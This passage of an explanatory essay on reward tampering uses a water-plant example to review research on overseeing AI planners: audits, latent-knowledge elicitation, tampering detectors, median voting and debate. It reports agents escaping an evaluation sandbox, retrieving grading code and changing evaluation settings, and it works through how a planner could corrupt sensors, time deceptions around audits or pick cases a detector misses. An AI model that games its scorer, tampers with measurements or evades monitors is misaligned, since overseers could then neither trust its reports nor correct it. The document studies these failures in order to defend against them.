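Accidents like this have affected released models. In its risk update for Claude Mythos, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of the written reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure does not by itself mean that a model learned to hide anything. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that such pressure does not yet seem to have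 been strong enough to seriously damage monitoring, but thinks that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons.

Teaching a model to disclose its shortcuts before training it with rewards has worked better than punishing the disclosures. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model on examples that acknowledged the influence of hints pointing to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They then trained it with rewards on questions where new kinds of hint showed which wrong answers would be rewarded.

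After the training by reward, 6 per cent of the prepared model's responses were undisclosed shortcuts, compared with 88 per cent for a model without the preparation and 99 per cent for a model that had instead learned to resist hints. The prepared model acknowledged the influence of hints 42 per cent of the time before this training and 94 per cent after it.

The preparation makes shortcuts visible but doesn't remove the reward for taking them. This still helps correctability, because engineers can repair a fault they know about. Turpin and colleagues taught the model to admit shortcuts by example, rather than by rewarding honest admissions. A reward for admissions might have led the model to confess to shortcuts it had not taken.

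### Agents that went looking for the scorer

Researchers had deliberately given the model something to exploit in all these experiments, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that nobody had planned. Two of its models had broken out of a sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

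OpenAI reports that some agents also changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code. Learning how a scorer works is preparation for gaming it, whereas changing its settings is tampering. Unlike Africa and Ting's models, these agents had to get past barriers to change the settings.

The incidents took place during evaluations, so we can't tell from them which training rewards produced the behaviour. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, discusses possible explanations in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He doubts that recent incidents come from models with coherent long-term schemes, and thinks current models mostly seek reward and the approval of whatever grades them. But he adds that a model with a real long-term aim could behave the same way in a test.

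A planner that seeks only a good grade still has a reason to tamper, so the distinction matters less for the water plant than it might seem. The incidents are evidence that capable agents will look for the mechanism that scores them, but they don't show whether an agent would have protected that mechanism if its developers had rewarded it for keeping the scores accurate.

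## How can anyone tell whether a part is doing its job?

To make the reward rise with the reliability of the sensors, the world model and the evaluator, somebody has to measure that reliability. Hoang says estimating the performance of the parts "seems to be an open problem". Training the world model separately doesn't avoid this problem, because the engineers at the water plant still needed laboratory findings to penalise the model's errors. In the rule R = S − k × U, U was the world model's own estimate of its uncertainty, and the planner could lower it without making the model more accurate.

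The engineers could add an inspector, a sixth part whose estimate of the world model's error replaces U in the formula. The planner would then gain whenever the inspector underestimated the error. If another inspector checked that one, the planner would gain from the new inspector's mistakes instead. Adding more inspectors would not end this regress.

The regress does less harm when each check is easier to verify than the thing it checks. Judging a world model is hard, but testing a laboratory is fairly easy. The engineers can add a known amount of lead to a bottle of clean water, send it in among the ordinary samples, and see whether the laboratory finds the lead. Nobody has to test the bottle first, because the engineers filled it themselves.

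### What random audits can enforce

Suppose an independent laboratory tests the plant's water each hour with probability p, and a false estimate costs the planner D points. In the example of the uncertainty penalty with k = 1, proper treatment was worth 7 points. The best deception, moving one sensor and silencing the others, was worth 10. The planner now compares

- treating the water properly: 7
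- deceiving: 10 − p × D

Honesty is the better strategy when p × D is more than 3. The laboratory therefore has to test more than 10 per cent of the time if D is 30, but only more than 1 per cent of the time if D is 300.

This penalty depends on an error the laboratory measured, whereas U was only the world model's own report. The planner also loses D points even if it didn't cause the error, so it has a reason to find faults before the laboratory does. At k = 2, the planner could earn 7.5 points by buying a sensor that misses lead and treating the water selectively. If the laboratory tests for lead and p × D is 4, that option falls to 3.5 points, below the 6.5 for full treatment with a new sensor.

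Real laboratories make mistakes, so suppose this one catches 80 per cent of false estimates and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones. Proper treatment is worth 7 − 0.05 × p × D and deception is worth 10 − 0.8 × p × D, so proper treatment is worth more only if p × D exceeds 4. With D at 30, the laboratory must test a little over 13 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the planner cannot interfere with the laboratory. A planner that could falsify the results would earn 10 points an hour instead of 7, so it would give up to 3 points an hour for the ability to do so. D does not affect this difference, so a heavier fine does not protect the laboratory.

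The samples also have to represent the water that people drink. A planner that could foresee the audits would treat the water properly during them and deceive the rest of the time, earning an average of 10 − 3p points. With audits 10 per cent of the time, it would earn 9.7 points, and again no fine would be large enough to help. Even unpredictable audits can miss a fault that only appears in rare conditions. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this problem, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

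Finally, someone must be able to check what is true. A laboratory can measure the amount of lead in a sample, but it is much harder to determine whether a new treatment will harm people in twenty years, or whether a plan with ten thousand steps includes one that disables a sensor.

### When nobody can check the answer

The planner's world model may contain the information that people lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

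Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its calculations must contain information about it. This information is the predictor's latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such information when people can't see it for themselves.

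More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect a diamond from the security system meant to guard it.

The natural approach is to add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it on easy cases, where they are confident of the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. Suppose the engineers at the water plant ask whether the water is safe:

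| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe water, sensor in the pipe | Yes | Yes |
| Contaminated water, sensor moved in plain view | No | No |
| Contaminated water, sensor moved without a trace | No | Yes |

Training can include only situations like those in the top two rows, because the engineers would give the wrong answer in the bottom row. If the engineers also make mistakes in the easy cases, the human simulator has an advantage. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong. A direct translator with perfect information matches 990 of the labels, while a human simulator could match all of them.

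Even honest translation is hard, because the predictor may not represent anything that corresponds to the human question. A person wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, but the predictor might record only what is at each point in space. The reporter would have to search all those points for the diamond and then describe its location in human terms. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the two descriptions ontology identification and consider it a crucial part of the problem.

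In 2021, some researchers working on how to get an agent to report what it knows expected that a year's work would bring them much closer to either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why it is hard. It defines an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. The paper first considers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it. A training method that has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training may then produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and an agent can learn to predict them, then every optimal agent is dishonest.

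The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee honesty, but not how likely training is to go wrong. A method might still favour honest reporters by examining their internal workings, or because translating happens to be simpler to learn than simulating a person. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem does not address ontology identification.

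*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to influence what a model learns from flawed feedback by describing the evaluator in every training prompt. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model judged users' answers to one-digit addition problems. When a user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level that had not appeared in training.

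The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. The 21.6 per cent is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed. The experiment was also fairly easy in one respect, because honesty was still rewarded more whenever s was below 1, and the model could tell from the descriptions when that was the case. The engineers at the plant could write such descriptions only if they knew when their own judgements were unreliable.

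In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles and labelled the slant of each. When they asked for unbiased writing, 64.8 per cent of the results were even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent without labels. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82 per cent, so labelling the faulty feedback undid only part of the damage.

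### Tests for tampered measurements

Detecting whether someone has tampered with a measurement is a narrower problem than finding out everything a model knows, and researchers can build tests for it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of examples. One consists of short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In a typical fake, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault always give the right shine and description.

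A detector could learn from 5,000 trusted programs, where the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, where they might be wrong. About 10 per cent of the untrusted programs were fakes that passed all three measurements. The detector never saw the true answers for the untrusted programs.

If two measurements indicate a diamond and a third doesn't, something has probably tampered with them without changing all three. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise this failed tampering from a language model's internal activity, hoping that it would also recognise fakes that passed every measurement. This method beat simple ones on two datasets, one of stories about an AI system trying to make a profit and one of artificial text-editing problems. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple ones, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a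 classifier trained on the true answers. On the last dataset, where the task was to tell whether a program that passed its tests was correct, none of the new methods beat the simplest ones.

These examples were fixed, so nothing in them had adapted to escape the detectors. A planner in training would adapt, as the models trained against a lie detector did.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that look for any unusual internal activity. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They gave the detectors trusted examples only of correct answers to easy questions, and the detectors had to pick out uses of the faulty rule on hard ones.

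The usual score for such a detector is the probability that it rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best method averaged 0.936 on one model, Mistral 7B, but 0.791 on another, Llama 3.1 8B. These figures come from the easier version of the test, where the detectors could also use the hard questions, but not labels showing which answers were faulty. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

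Suppose that at the water plant, the suspicion ratings of normal and anomalous cases each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the engineers accept false alarms in 1 per cent of normal cases. A detector with a score of 0.936 would then catch about 43 per cent of the anomalies, and one with a score of 0.791 would catch about 12 per cent.

Even the weaker detector might deter the planner. If the detector ran every hour, deceiving would raise the planner's chance of a fine by about 11 percentage points, so a 28-point fine would, on average, take away slightly more than the 3 points gained. But this works only while the planner can't tell which deceptions the detector misses. If the planner learned to choose only from that 88 per cent, it would never be fined for deceiving.

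Some recent work looks for hidden knowledge without waiting for an anomaly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Another language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. Writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue helped the auditor most in every setting. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less. The researchers could check the auditor's guesses because they had planted the secrets, but nobody could check guesses that way if the secret were a fact about the world that people didn't know.

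*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from June 2026, reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has put anomaly detection mostly "on the back burner" because nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on using a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how it will behave, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

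The account illustrates the difference with the question of what share of whole numbers below about a billion have an even number of prime factors. If 600 out of 1,000 tested numbers do, ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 60 per cent. The approach ARC favours would start by presuming 50 per cent and adjust only for the numbers tested, which are so small a share of the total that the estimate would stay at almost exactly 50 per cent. This caution would be useful with a network that behaves well only when somebody is testing it.

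ARC has an algorithm of this kind that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling, at least for typical random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure. According to the account, ARC does not yet fully understand how to find and use that structure in even one non-trivial example. In *Returning to ARC*, the new executive director estimates that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI.

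AI systems could speed up this research, but checking their work leads to the same regress. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists eliciting latent knowledge as a task that is hard to supervise, unlike problems that have public benchmarks. It cites Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because humans judge the work imperfectly and miss errors.

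### Five sensors and a median

Hoang proposes building many copies of each part and combining their outputs. The simplest reason is that computers crash, and a planner with only one reward rule would then get no reward. Corruption is harder to handle because a corrupted copy keeps sending numbers, which somebody may have chosen to mislead. Hoang therefore recommends combining the outputs with robust rules, which still work when some of the copies are malicious.

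The median is such a rule. Suppose the planner neglects the water, so its true score is 2. Three of the plant's five sensors are sound and give scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2, but the planner has corrupted the other two, which both give 10. The average is 5.2, while the median, the middle value when all five are in order, is 2.2. As long as fewer than half the sensors are corrupt, the median can't fall outside the range of the sound readings, whatever the corrupt sensors report. If the planner corrupts a third sensor so that it also gives 10, the median becomes 10.

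Using the median therefore makes the planner lose more points by tampering. If it loses 1.2 points for each sensor it corrupts and gains 3 from successful tampering, corrupting one sensor is worthwhile but corrupting three is not. This protection works only if the planner has to corrupt each sensor separately. If all five send their readings through one cable, or the planner can overwrite the program that finds the median, a single action is enough.

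Taking the median doesn't correct for a blind spot that all the sensors share. Under selective treatment, all five sensors miss the lead and give a score of 9 instead of 5, so the median is also 9. Adding more sensors with the same blind spot would not change it.

Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. Suppose each sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of the five is wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But if a cause common to all five produces half of each sensor's errors, that figure rises to about 5.1 per cent. Adding more sensors of the same kind could never reduce it below 5 per cent.

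A different kind of sensor could give a different reading, but the median might discard it. If the engineers replace one of the five with a sensor that detects lead, the scores under selective treatment are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 5, and the median is still 9. A rule that discards minority readings to guard against corruption also discards them when they are right. If a disagreement lasts, the engineers would do better to call the laboratory than to settle it by a vote.

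### Admitting a stronger part

The same conflict arises when a new part is better than the old ones. Some newcomers may be malicious, as in Hoang's upgrade problem, and scoring by the median suggests a limit on how many to admit. If the plant has five trusted evaluators, it can add up to four new ones, and the median of all nine scores will stay within the range of the trusted scores even if all four newcomers are malicious, but this is no longer guaranteed if it adds a fifth.

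But the limit also reduces the influence of accurate new evaluators. Suppose the four new evaluators correctly detect a harm that the old ones miss, and therefore give a lower score than any of them. The median will then be the lowest of the old scores, and the plant will gain little from its better evaluators. To get the full benefit, the engineers would eventually have to let the new evaluators outvote the old ones.

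One way to test a new part is to run it alongside the old ones for a trial period and compare its estimates with laboratory results. An honest part would pass, but so would a deceptive part that could detect when the trial ended. A longer trial would only delay the deception. Random audits are better because they can continue after the part has joined. Even so, if the laboratory checks a random 10 per cent of hourly estimates, a part that starts to deceive will go undetected for ten hours on average, which may be long enough to poison a town.

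Hoang also points to a proposal for many weaker algorithms to supervise a stronger one. Harris and colleagues describe some evidence on how well this works, from experiments in which Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weak model's answers. The strong model avoided some of the weak model's errors but copied others. Harris and colleagues suggest that it copies systematic errors most readily because they are simple to learn. A blind spot shared by all the old parts would be a systematic error.

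### What a proof can certify

Another way to end the regress would be a proof that anybody could check. Some proofs need very little checking. Suppose the world model has to multiply two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Neural networks do this sort of multiplication constantly. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, but a checker that receives the claimed answer, C, can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether

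A × (B × r) = C × r

Each test takes about 3 million steps. A wrong C passes a test at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 tests, each with a fresh random column, is less than one in a million. Running all 20 tests takes about 6 per cent as much work as computing C, and the checker doesn't need to trust the machine that computed it.

In an interactive proof, the checker also asks questions. Suppose the world model reports that two bottles of water differ, but an engineer can see no difference. The engineer can test this 20 times, each time picking a bottle at random, hiding its label and asking the world model which one it is. If the bottles were identical, the world model would have about one chance in a million of getting every answer right. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince the engineer that the bottles differ, but wouldn't show which one is safe to drink.

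Hoang suggested rewarding a planner for proving that it has behaved correctly. This is harder than rewarding a proof that the product of A and B is C, because somebody would first have to define correct behaviour in precise mathematical terms.

Debate may need less precision. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who could not find the answer alone. Suppose one system claims a year's 1,024 contamination readings add up to a certain total, and its opponent disagrees. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If the overall total is wrong, either the halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. In the second case, the opponent picks a wrong half and asks for the totals of its two halves. After at most ten rounds, they are arguing about a single reading, which the judge can look up.

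Most disputes don't divide into parts as neatly as a sum does. A dishonest debater might make an argument so tangled that its opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, a June 2025 post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is about this problem, which is called obfuscation.

Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the calculation was done correctly. When the plant's sensor fouled, the parts all calculated correctly from an outdated error rate, so a proof would have confirmed every step. Cryptographic signatures have a similar limit. They can show that a reading came unaltered from a particular sensor, but not that the sensor is still in the outlet pipe.

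Debate could help here if one system pointed out that the sensor was in a tank of clean water, since the judge would then know what to check. But if the other system denied it, the judge could not settle the matter from the recorded readings, and somebody would have to inspect the pipe.
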